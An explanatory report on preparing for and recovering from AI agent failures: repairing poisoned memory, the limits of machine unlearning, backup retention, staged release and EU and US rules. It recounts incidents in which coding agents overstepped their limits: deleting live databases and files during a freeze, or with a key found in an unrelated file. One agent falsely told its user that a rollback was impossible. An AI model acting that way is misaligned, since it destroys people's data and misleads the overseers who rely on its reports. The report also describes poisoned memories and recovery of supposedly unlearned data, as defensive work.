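4. **Remove.** It deletes the false memory and quarantines the unsupported notes that repeat its content, so that investigators can read them but the agent can't.
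5. **Rerun.** The agent repeats only the affected steps that it needs for a corrected answer.

A note that customer 88 prefers email would survive, because it came from the customer's own message.

In 150 test cases, this method gave a correct new answer 85.3% of the time and preserved all the genuine memories. The best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair, gave a correct answer 77.3% of the time. However, when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, which recomputed more. The shop should therefore test the repaired memory on new requests before relying on it. Step 3 is a likely weakness because it can keep a whole plan when a single unaffected source supports part of it.

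The method also needs the links from step 1, which an ordinary text log may not contain. A simpler record of who or what supplied each memory is still useful. *memorywire* (2026) reports that deleting everything from untrusted sources was the best of seven recovery procedures tried on a store with 30 planted entries. This procedure failed when a genuine memory from a trusted source included a false instruction, as in "gold members get free delivery and need no receipt". None of the automatic procedures that spared the rest of the store could remove these instructions, so a person has to separate the true part of the memory from the false part.

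Ding and colleagues point out that when an agent summarizes its memories, it may destroy the links to the originals, so nobody can tell which summaries contain a deleted fact. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who claims to have repaired an agent list which derived items they fixed and tested, and which they could not reach.

### Poisoned documents and training data

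A search index is easier to clean, because each document remains a separate item. Suppose somebody uploads a false returns policy that allows refunds after two years. The search software splits it into passages and stores them among thousands of others. If every passage is labelled with its document, uploader and date, the shop can delete only the false ones. Employees can then use the traces to find the runs that read those passages, and review the refunds and any memories the agent wrote during them.

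The shop has to check more than the agent's final answers. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed private facts in an agent's prompt, search store or weights, then examined six places where the facts might reappear, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. In one case, a filter removed a person's date of birth from the answer, but the search result inside the agent still contained it. When a fact was in the prompt or the search store, the agent exposed it on 22–86% of queries. Two standard tests, which examine only what the model itself has learned, detected no leak.

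Damage from poisoned training data is much harder to repair. During training, every example adjusts the same weights, so no separate part of the model corresponds to the bad examples. The most useful records are a list of the examples used in each training run, with their sources, and a copy of the model saved before the run. If the shop fine-tuned its model (trained it further on its own data) using 5,000 old refund decisions, and 200 came from a dishonest clerk, the shop can remove those 200 and repeat the fine-tuning from the saved copy. Restoring last month's version would not help if that version had already been trained on the clerk's decisions.

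If the bad data was in the vendor's original training set, a true repair may require training the whole model again. Some training procedures reduce the amount that has to be repeated, but only if the developer used them when first training the model (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*).

### Why unlearning is unreliable

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that expense by removing certain information from a trained model. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues for a strict definition, under which the altered model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from the start on the same data without the part to be forgotten.

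Most methods for language models only make certain outputs less likely. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and distinguish it from removal, which eliminates the data's influence on the weights. After suppression, a model may refuse to give a customer's address but still contain it.

Even fully removing data from a model doesn't guarantee the desired output, because the model can generate information it never saw. For example, a model trained without a phone number may still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. In the example of the shop's dishonest clerk, a model retrained without the 200 decisions could still approve bad claims for other reasons.

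Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell hidden information from removed information. In one version, they used the years of major events in the twentieth century:

1. **Unlearn.** They applied an unlearning method to all the facts.
2. **Split.** They divided the facts at random into five groups of 157.
3. **Retrain.** They taught the model four of the groups again.
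4. **Test.** They asked about the fifth group, which they had not taught again.

Knowing the date of one event barely helps with the date of an unrelated one, so if accuracy on the fifth group recovers, the information must still have been in the weights. With the methods tested, accuracy on facts from the model's original training recovered to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. The questions were multiple choice, so even a perfectly cleaned model would guess some correctly, but accuracy came too close to its original level for guessing to explain the result.

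Later work has found simpler ways to recover the information. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model invented personal details about 400 people and then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. Many such methods make the correct answer less likely. If a postcode begins with N, the method may push N to the bottom of the model's ranking, where its position still identifies it. By choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position, the team recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes from a model that produced nonsense when asked directly. An ordinary customer can't do this because it requires access to the model's internal scores.

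These methods appear to change mainly the last stages of the model's computation. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found little change in the first two-thirds of the layers, the successive steps through which a model processes text. In September 2026, K-Bench found that none of twenty published methods demonstrably removed a secret from the weights. The one intervention that made models forget selectively worked by corrupting the input, which left the secret in the weights.

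More recent results are somewhat better. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) changes how unlearning updates the weights. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material, models unlearned with the new updates recovered less of that material than models unlearned with the usual ones. With one unlearning objective, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the material. This is progress against a limited attack, but an attacker with more of the data or a different method might still succeed.

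Until an unlearning method withstands much stronger attacks, the shop should treat a vendor's statement that a model has "forgotten" something as a claim only about the model's usual outputs. It is safer to keep customers' addresses out of the training data and in a database, where they can be deleted.

### Retired models and weights that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had kept a copy. A shop that rents its model has only its own instructions, settings and data, and depends on the vendor for the rest. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (August 2026) collected complaints from Reddit users, some of whom said that Google had abandoned the Gemini model they preferred. Such complaints are weak evidence about quality, but they show that the vendor decides how long a model remains available. The host's withdrawal of models from Sarkar's ranking is firmer evidence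 of this dependence.

If the vendor retires the refund agent's model, the shop loses its known-good version even if it has saved everything else. Instructions written for the old model may work badly with the new one, so the shop should run its test cases on the replacement while both models are available. Once the old model is gone, the shop can compare the replacement only with saved results, and it can no longer rerun old incidents on the model that caused them.

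Developers who publish a model's weights can't recall them, because anyone can download them, run them on a private machine and pass them on. Discussing the GPT-4o withdrawal, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute said that with an open-source model, "you can't roll these things back." The developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but existing copies keep working. Stolen weights also keep working, and the developer may not know who has them.

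Unlearning offers little protection against anyone who has the weights, because they can retrain the model as Deeb and Roger did. A vendor that keeps its weights private can refuse to let customers retrain the model this way, and can put filters around it.

If the shop uses downloadable weights, it can keep the exact model it tested for as long as it likes, because no vendor can retire its copy. But if the developer discovers a serious fault and withdraws the model, the shop's copy will keep issuing refunds until an employee hears about the fault and replaces the model.

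## Why must recovery be prepared before deployment?

An operator has to prepare for recovery before deployment because most of what recovery needs can't be created afterwards. A company can restore an earlier model or a deleted database only if somebody kept a copy. Cases in which agents destroyed data test this claim fairly well, because the loss is easy to see and the people affected often report what they recovered.

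### Five cases of lost data

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent still had write access during the freeze. Lemkin posted at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked when he tried it.

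On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, and its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found a key in an unrelated file and made one call, and nine seconds later the data was gone. Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete volumes.

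Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. Railway used its own systems to recover the database about two days later. The company says PocketOS got all its data back, while PC Gamer says only that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". Both could be true if that backup was recent enough.

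Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a smaller loss from July 2026. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing database structure, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this comparison, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those holding the site's users and reviews.

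In September 2026, another developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project on a Windows computer. The agent wrote a script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. By the developer's count, relayed in Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), the script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 7,332 from the old copy and 48,218 from the live project. It also damaged the project's Git history, which stores earlier versions of its files, because the history was in the same folder. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost the files' contents. Nobody has confirmed the numbers, which come from a Reddit post by the developer that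 has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

The last case may not involve an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished weeks before the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a claim by a newspaper's unnamed sources that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted it. TV4 investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", "not AI", according to Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. TV4's statement deserves more weight than anonymous sources, though the production company, which should know most, is on record only as reporting a "technical failure". Whatever the cause, the backup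 had not worked, but the raw footage survived, according to TV4's programme director.

| Case | What allowed the deletion | Where the backups were | What came back | Who restored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to the live database | In Replit's rollback system | The data, according to Lemkin | Lemkin, using Replit's rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A key covering the whole hosting account | With the deleted volume, and at another site | A three-month-old copy, then all or nearly all the data | PocketOS, then Railway |
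| Personal website, July 2026 | Direct access to the live database | Outside the live database | Most of the data | The developer |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Permission to delete files beyond the test copy | In the same folder, with no current copy elsewhere | File names, but no reported recovery of the contents | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Television season, October 2026 | Disputed | In a system that did not work | Nothing, but editors can cut the raw footage again | The production company |

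The outcome depended mainly on whether there was a working copy that the same mistake could not affect. Instructions made little difference. Lemkin had declared a freeze, Cursor's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked, and the developer in September had told Claude Code to leave the working files alone. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems that carry out an agent's calls have to enforce the limits. A model can produce a plausible but incorrect account of its mistake, so the agent's written explanation, which Crane treats as a confession, may not describe the real cause.

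These cases are self-selected, so they can't show how often agents destroy data or how often victims recover it. People post about disasters, but rarely about deletions that were reversed in five minutes. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. But Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a count of cases doesn't show how many agents worked normally.

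Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same call and asked on the support forum whether Railway had any copy (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread ends there, with no sign that anyone looked for a disaster backup. Crane's post had a larger audience, which may explain the different outcomes, or the employee may not have known what Railway could recover.

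### What nobody can create afterwards

An operator can reverse a deletion or an overwrite only if a copy of the earlier data exists somewhere else. For example, if a service overwrites a customer's address, neither an operator nor a better model can work out the old address from the new one.

Facts that nobody logged are lost in the same way. According to Microsoft's advice on responding to AI incidents, many AI services log little and delete records early to protect users' privacy, which limits what investigators can establish. Microsoft recommends settling this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident, because the decision does not get easier under time pressure.

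The shop also needs a baseline measured before the fault. Suppose a false rule enters the agent's memory in March and doubles its wrong refunds from 1% to 2% of difficult cases. If the shop first measures the agent in June, it will record 2% as normal, and later tests will show no change.

A company can still decide during an incident who may stop the service, but it loses time. The refund agent handles about 417 requests an hour, so if an engineer needs three hours to find a manager willing to switch off refunds, the agent handles another 1,250 requests in that time. At PocketOS, nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, so only a limit already in force could have stopped the call.

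The case for preparation is strongest for copies, logs and baselines. It is weaker for the organisational side, which can be improvised, though slowly. Recovery requires information that already exists, but that information sometimes survives by luck, without anyone having planned for it.

### How long backups have to last

A backup made after a fault began contains the fault. Backups therefore have to outlast the detection delay.

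Suppose the fault begins on day 0 and the shop discovers it *D* days later. The shop makes a copy every *I* days and keeps each one for *R* days. It made its last clean copy at some point in the *I* days before the fault, so on the day of discovery that copy is between *D* and *D* + *I* days old. The shop can be certain of still having it only if

*R* ≥ *D* + *I*.

If the shop keeps daily backups for 30 days but takes 60 days to detect a fault, the fault had already been there for 30 days when the shop made its oldest surviving backup, so none of the 30 backups is clean.

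Railway's *Backups* gives the real schedules of one hosting company, which make the rule easy to apply:

| Schedule | Each copy kept for | Longest delay that surely leaves a clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 days |
| Monthly (every 30 days) | 89 days | 59 days |

Railway also offers a continuous archive for MySQL databases that can restore the state at a chosen second, but keeps it for only seven days. The daily copies and the archive are enough for a loss as obvious as PocketOS's, which the company noticed almost at once, but not for a fault that nobody notices for weeks. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, a delay the monthly copies would cover. Anthropic took more than 62 days to discover the false police tip. After that long, a monthly copy from before the fault would probably still exist, but the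 shop couldn't count on it.

The rule assumes that someone stops the automatic expiry as soon as the fault is discovered. If the shop spends another ten days investigating while old copies keep expiring, it must add those ten days to *D*. Suspending expiry should therefore be among the first steps in any response, and the person on call needs permission to do it.

Restoring an entire old copy also erases the genuine records made since, as PocketOS found when it restored one from three months earlier. An old copy is more useful as a reference. If the traces show that the agent changed 400 customer records wrongly, employees can use the old copy to correct those 400 and leave the rest of the database unchanged.

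### Limiting what the agent can destroy

The first step is an inventory of everything the agent could do, with what it would take to reverse each action and when that stops being possible. For the refund agent it might begin like this:

| Action | What a reversal needs | When it stops being possible |
|---|---|---|
| Edit an address | The old address, saved with the edit | When the shop deletes the edit history |
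| Issue a refund | The payment reference | When the money arrives (after that, the shop can only charge the customer again) |
| Delete a customer's record | Delayed deletion or a separate backup | When the delay has ended and the last clean copy has expired |
| Email a customer | Nothing reverses it | When the email leaves, so the shop might hold it for ten minutes |

The inventory must cover everything the agent's permissions allow, because a list of its intended tasks would miss the worst cases. At PocketOS, a list of tasks for a coding agent would not have included deleting the production database, but the key in the unrelated file allowed it. Crane writes that every Railway key had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Before the incident, a customer could have tested whether the domain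 key allowed deletion by trying to delete a worthless volume with it.

Command names can also be misleading. The command that emptied the database in July was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison but is safe only when the shadow database is a scratch copy.

**Backups need their own credentials.** If the agent's key can delete both the data and the backups, one mistake can remove both. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) draws on the PocketOS case to recommend isolating backups and treating agents like employees with privileged access. For the shop, this means the refund agent's key can't read, delete or reschedule the backups, and at least one copy is in an account the agent has no key for. The developer in September could have got most of this protection by regularly sending the project to a remote Git server where the agent had no permission to delete it.

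**Delayed deletion** protects data even when the agent is sure that it should delete it. Railway's dashboard already worked this way before the incident:

1. Someone asks the system to delete a volume.
2. The system takes the volume out of use and schedules the real deletion for 48 hours later.
3. It emails the account's owner a link for restoring the volume.
4. If nobody uses the link, the system erases the data when the 48 hours are over.

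Cursor's call bypassed this delay. Within days, Railway made deletions through either route wait 48 hours, and it now also delays deleting the backups. When another customer deleted the wrong volume in May, they were told they could restore it with the emailed link (shawn-gay (2026), in *Postgres DB Recovery*).

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Programmers debating the case on Hacker News, a discussion site, doubted that confirmations would help, because an agent trying to delete the volume would answer yes to "are you sure?" and make a second call if deletion required one. One programmer described a better version, in which the first call returns a list of everything that would be deleted and a code that approves only that deletion. The list could help an agent notice its mistake, but a careless agent could still send the code. A delay doesn't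 depend on the agent's judgement, as long as the agent lacks permission to shorten it.

A two-day delay may be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the data is gone by six on Sunday, before engineers who have the weekend off return on Monday morning. A week would be safer. Delayed deletion also protects only against the operation it covers. Soon after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost all the tables of a live database through a command run inside the database (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The command did not delete the volume, so the delay did not apply. The customer had read Railway's post about PocketOS and expected a similar rescue, but learned from the replies that Railway could not reverse commands run inside a database.

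**Spending and rate limits** restrict how much an agent can do before anyone notices. Suppose the shop normally refunds £12,000 an hour, and one night the agent starts paying ten times the correct amount. Without a limit, it pays out £960,000 in eight hours. With a cap of £15,000 an hour, it pays out at most £120,000. It would reach the cap after seven and a half minutes, which could trigger an alarm to wake someone. The cap would not stop ten wrong £40 refunds a day, because they add too little to the normal total to reach it.

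The same idea works for deletions. In the September case, the script should have deleted 7,332 files. If the system had paused it for approval after 8,000 deletions, at least 40,000 of the working files would have survived. To set that limit, the developer would have needed only a rough estimate of how many files the old copy contained.

### Releasing the agent in stages

In a staged release, the operator first gives a new version of a service a small share of the work, or limited powers, and expands these as results come in. The refund agent could begin by proposing decisions that clerks carry out. It might then handle 5% of requests on its own, with refunds of up to £50, before taking on the rest.

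How quickly the shop should send more requests to a new version depends on how long faults take to show. Suppose the new version would pay out on 20 forged receipts a day at full traffic, and the shop typically discovers a forgery after three weeks. If the new version handles every request from the start, it will pay out on 420 forgeries before the shop discovers the first, compared with 21 if it handles 5% of requests. But if the shop goes from 5% to 100% within a week, as it might for an ordinary website update, everyone will have the faulty version two weeks before the shop discovers the first forgery. Each stage should therefore last longer than the shop takes to detect the faults that matter most, even though this delays improvements.

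Early stages may also lack the conditions that cause the failure. According to InternetUA, the developer in September had already completed ten similar jobs without trouble. Ten successful runs are weak evidence of safety, and they were no evidence of how the agent handles junctions if none of them required it to delete a folder full of junctions. A staged release should deliberately include rare and difficult cases, in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm.

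### Working without the service

The shop needs a way to keep working while the agent, or its data, is unavailable. The day after PocketOS lost its database was a Saturday, and the rental companies that used it had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. If PocketOS had emailed each company a list of the next week's bookings every night, which is much simpler than keeping a full backup, the staff could have worked from a printout.

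A fallback should not depend on whatever has just failed. *Railway outage postmortem* (Jake, 2026), a reposted statement, reports that Railway's own control systems went offline in May 2026 when Google suspended several accounts, including Railway's. Railway had spread these systems over several data centres to protect against failures such as a fire in one of them, but they all relied on the same Google account. A customer who kept both the main service and its fallback on Railway could have lost both that day.

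### Provider contacts and contract terms

A customer whose data is on a provider's machines may need the provider's help to recover it. Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes by posting on X. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. He has since called for providers to publish recovery commitments.

Before signing, a customer can ask for terms that specify which deletions the provider can reverse and for how long, whether it keeps copies that customers can't see, who may request them, and how soon an engineer has to respond on a weekend. Large customers can negotiate such terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract. It can still read the provider's documentation and keep a copy of its data elsewhere if the recovery provisions are inadequate. Crane found the sentence "wiping a volume deletes all backups"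 in Railway's documentation too late to act on it.

Many of the programmers on Hacker News blamed Crane for that, arguing that anyone who runs a business on a single provider should understand how it stores backups and keep a copy somewhere else. Crane's answer, quoted by PC Gamer, compared his suppliers to a carmaker whose airbags don't deploy because they don't exist. He has a point about the marketing, but customers have good reason to check their assumptions about backups, because they suffer first when those assumptions are wrong.

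### Response plans and restore drills

A response plan records who does what, so that nobody has to work it out during the incident. Microsoft recommends one named person in command, who needs clear authority but not the deepest technical knowledge. Its own teams work in three stages. They try to reduce the active harm within the first hour, for instance by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they search for related cases and extend the protections. The third stage is the permanent fix, which can take longer. Because the model's output varies, they keep monitoring the system after each stage instead of relying on one successful test.

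Tech Policy Press (2024) lists ways to restrict a service, from blocking individual users and limiting how often they can send requests to disabling features and, as a last resort, shutting down the model. It adds that these tools work best if the company has decided in advance when to use each one and who makes the decision. For the refund agent, the plan might let the on-call engineer switch off refunds without asking anyone, but require a director's approval before the shop reclaims money from customers.

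The plan also has to include the backups, and the only way to find out whether they work is to restore one. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified." In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer had two good backups from April 2026, which Railway had locked so that they could not expire. Each attempt to restore them created a new volume that never connected to the database, and the system then deleted it, so the customer couldn't use the data even though it was safe.

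In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, confused two nearly identical windows and deleted 300 gigabytes of live data. According to Voss, the team discovered over the next eighteen hours that none of its five backup mechanisms had been working. If each had failed independently one time in ten, all five would have failed together only once in 100,000 times, so a more likely explanation is that nobody had been testing them.

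A drill should measure the recovery time, from the start until the service works again, and the recovery point, the age of the newest data that comes back. Suppose the shop's employees spend 40 minutes of a drill finding somebody who has the password for the backups, two and a half hours copying the data and 50 minutes checking it. The recovery time is four hours, during which about 1,700 customers would have written to the refund agent. The shop may not be able to copy the data much faster, but it can easily avoid the 40-minute search for the password. If the shop makes its backup at two in the morning and a real failure comes at five in the afternoon, it will also lose 15 hours of records, covering some 6,250 requests.

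The final check should cover more than row counts. A restored AI service has to include the instructions, memory, search index and settings that belong together, and employees should run the agent's usual test cases on it. All of this has to happen in an isolated copy. In August 2026, an agent deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

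There is little good evidence on how many organisations have tested such a plan. Microsoft says, without giving figures, that many have not yet set up their AI systems to produce the necessary warning signals, so they may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press found that the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after deployment. That assessment is two years old, and the companies may have unpublished plans. Neither source measured whether a plan works when somebody tries it.

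### The case against so much preparation

Most of the individual measures are inexpensive, although cost is the most common objection to them. Suppose the shop's database takes up 100 gigabytes. Seven daily copies, four weekly ones and twelve monthly ones would take up 2.3 terabytes, which would cost £46 a month at £20 per terabyte. With those copies, the shop could recover from an error that went unnoticed for about eleven months. A quarterly drill that occupies two engineers for four hours takes 32 hours of work a year. By comparison, after the PocketOS deletion, Crane spent a whole day helping customers reconstruct their bookings, and expected the remaining mismatches in the billing records to take weeks to resolve.

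Whether these preparations are worthwhile depends on the chance of a serious loss, which nobody can estimate from self-selected cases. Preparations that cost £2,000 a year pay for themselves if they prevent one £100,000 loss in 50 years. There was little to lose on the personal website in July, so ordinary backups were probably enough, and quarterly drills would have been excessive. Keeping copies for longer also reduces privacy, because the shop's backups will hold former customers' addresses long after the shop removed them from the live database.

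A more serious objection is that the restrictions remove the reason for having an agent. On Hacker News, Crane proposed requiring a human for all destructive actions. Another participant replied that a company might as well remove those functions from its interface, because it could no longer automate anything that involves deletion. They suggested waiting periods, narrower permissions and extra protection for the most valuable data instead. I think this reply is largely right. Human approval slows the agent every time, including the thousands of times it is right. A separate backup or a delayed deletion doesn't slow it, and a full log adds only a few microseconds. A sensible shop would start with these and keep human approval for the few actions they can't cover, such as very large refunds.

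The hardest objection to answer is that nobody foresees the failure that happens. Crane did not know what his key could do, and few people would have thought of junctions. Software companies tend to guard against each kind of accident after it happens. Railway extended its delay, and the makers of Prisma announced in July 2026 that version 8 would have neither a shadow database nor a reset command (Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). These changes protect later users from the same accident, but an agent with broad permissions may cause the same loss in another way.

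However, much of the preparation doesn't require predicting the cause of a loss. A copy that the agent can't reach is equally useful whether the data disappeared because of a junction, a misread command or a tired engineer, and one would have helped TV4's editors no matter who deleted their season. The shop has to predict only the kinds of loss, which are far fewer than the causes. This kind of preparation helps less with harm outside the shop's own systems. A backup can't help if the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, so the shop has to rely on limits and approval beforehand for such actions.

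### Where improvised recovery has worked

People without a good plan have sometimes recovered a great deal. While Railway was still investigating, Crane and his customers rebuilt bookings from Stripe payment records, calendar entries and confirmation emails. The developer in the July case found some of the missing data in other parts of the system. According to its own report, GitLab restored its database from a copy an engineer had made for unrelated tests about six hours before the deletion.

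In each case, the information was already somewhere the deletion did not reach. Stripe had the payments because it had processed them, and the customers had the emails because PocketOS had sent them. A service that deals with many outside parties therefore leaves more material for reconstruction than one that works alone on a single disk. After a total loss, the refund shop could recover most of its refunds from the payment provider's statement. It could not recover the reasons for those refunds, or the requests that the agent refused, which never led to a payment.

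Improvised recovery also tends to produce records that don't match. Stripe kept billing PocketOS's newest customers even though they had no account in the restored database.

Recovery goes better if someone quickly preserves what is left. The Railway customer who lost all the tables of a database copied its files before restarting anything. The customer then began to reconstruct the contents from the write-ahead log, where the database records each change before making it. A restart or continued use could have overwritten that log. The customer had no plan for this accident, but knew enough about the database to leave it alone before copying its files.

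## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws on AI services mostly require companies to keep records, report serious incidents and let people intervene. Very few legal provisions deal with whether a company can recover from an incident. The clearest recommendations on rollback and tested response plans are in non-binding official guidance. Many of the legal duties start only in 2027 or 2028, and they cover fewer services than one might expect.

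### Which services the EU rules cover

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. An agent that issues refunds for kettles is in none of these areas, so the high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the shop that uses it.

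That would change if the shop bought a second agent to screen job applications. The software company that sells the screening agent would be its provider, and the shop would be a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system. The Act gives providers and deployers different duties.

Neither would have to carry out most of them yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties, which should have started on 2 August 2026:

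| High-risk system | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as the screening agent | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the software company sells its first screening agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. An agent rarely stays the same for that long, but deciding which changes are significant may be hard. Switching to a new model might end the exemption and adding a sentence to the instructions might not, though either can change which applicants the agent rejects.

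### Records

The **logging** requirement is law and binds providers from the dates above. Under *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after release. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

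For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider could therefore log only each applicant's score and the time, and argue that this is enough. An investigator could not tell from this log why the agent rejected somebody, because that requires the text the model received and the version that was running.

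**Keeping the logs (law, binding on deployers from the same dates).** *Article 26* of the Act, published by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Some incidents take longer than that to detect. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, about seven months later, and a deployer that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the records of such an incident. The requirement covers only logs under the deployer's control, and when a shop rents its agent, the vendor may hold the most useful records.

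### Oversight, fail-safe plans and correction

**Human oversight (law, from the same dates).** *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system in a safe state. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

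The requirement for a safe state matters because stopping an agent between two linked steps can leave the work half done. But reversing an output is easier than reversing its effects. A recruiter can change a rejection into an invitation in a few seconds, but the applicant has still lost the job if the employer has already hired somebody else.

**Fail-safe plans.** *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so these plans are optional. DATUREX's *Recital 75* reproduces the Act's explanation of a fail-safe plan as a mechanism for safely interrupting the system when something abnormal happens. A provider could meet that description without being able to restore anything.

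The same article requires systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to declare each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A non-deterministic system can have consistent accuracy. For example, an agent's accuracy is consistent if it wrongly rejects 2% of applicants every month, even if it would judge some applicants differently on a second attempt. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and until they exist, providers have a lot of freedom in choosing how to test.

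**Monitoring after release (law, binding on providers).** *Article 72*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The plan for doing this is part of the technical documentation, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

**Correction (law, from the postponed dates).** Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. These measures apply to the system, and don't oblige anyone to find and reconsider the applicants whom the agent has already wrongly rejected, though other laws, such as those against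 discrimination, may give the applicants a claim.

### Incident reports

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The definition, included in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the screening agent rejected women because of their sex, that would probably count as a serious incident.

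Two American states have rules for developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A shop that only rents a model has no reporting duty under either law.

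| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most serious incidents | 15 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| EU, a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU, widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The same |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |

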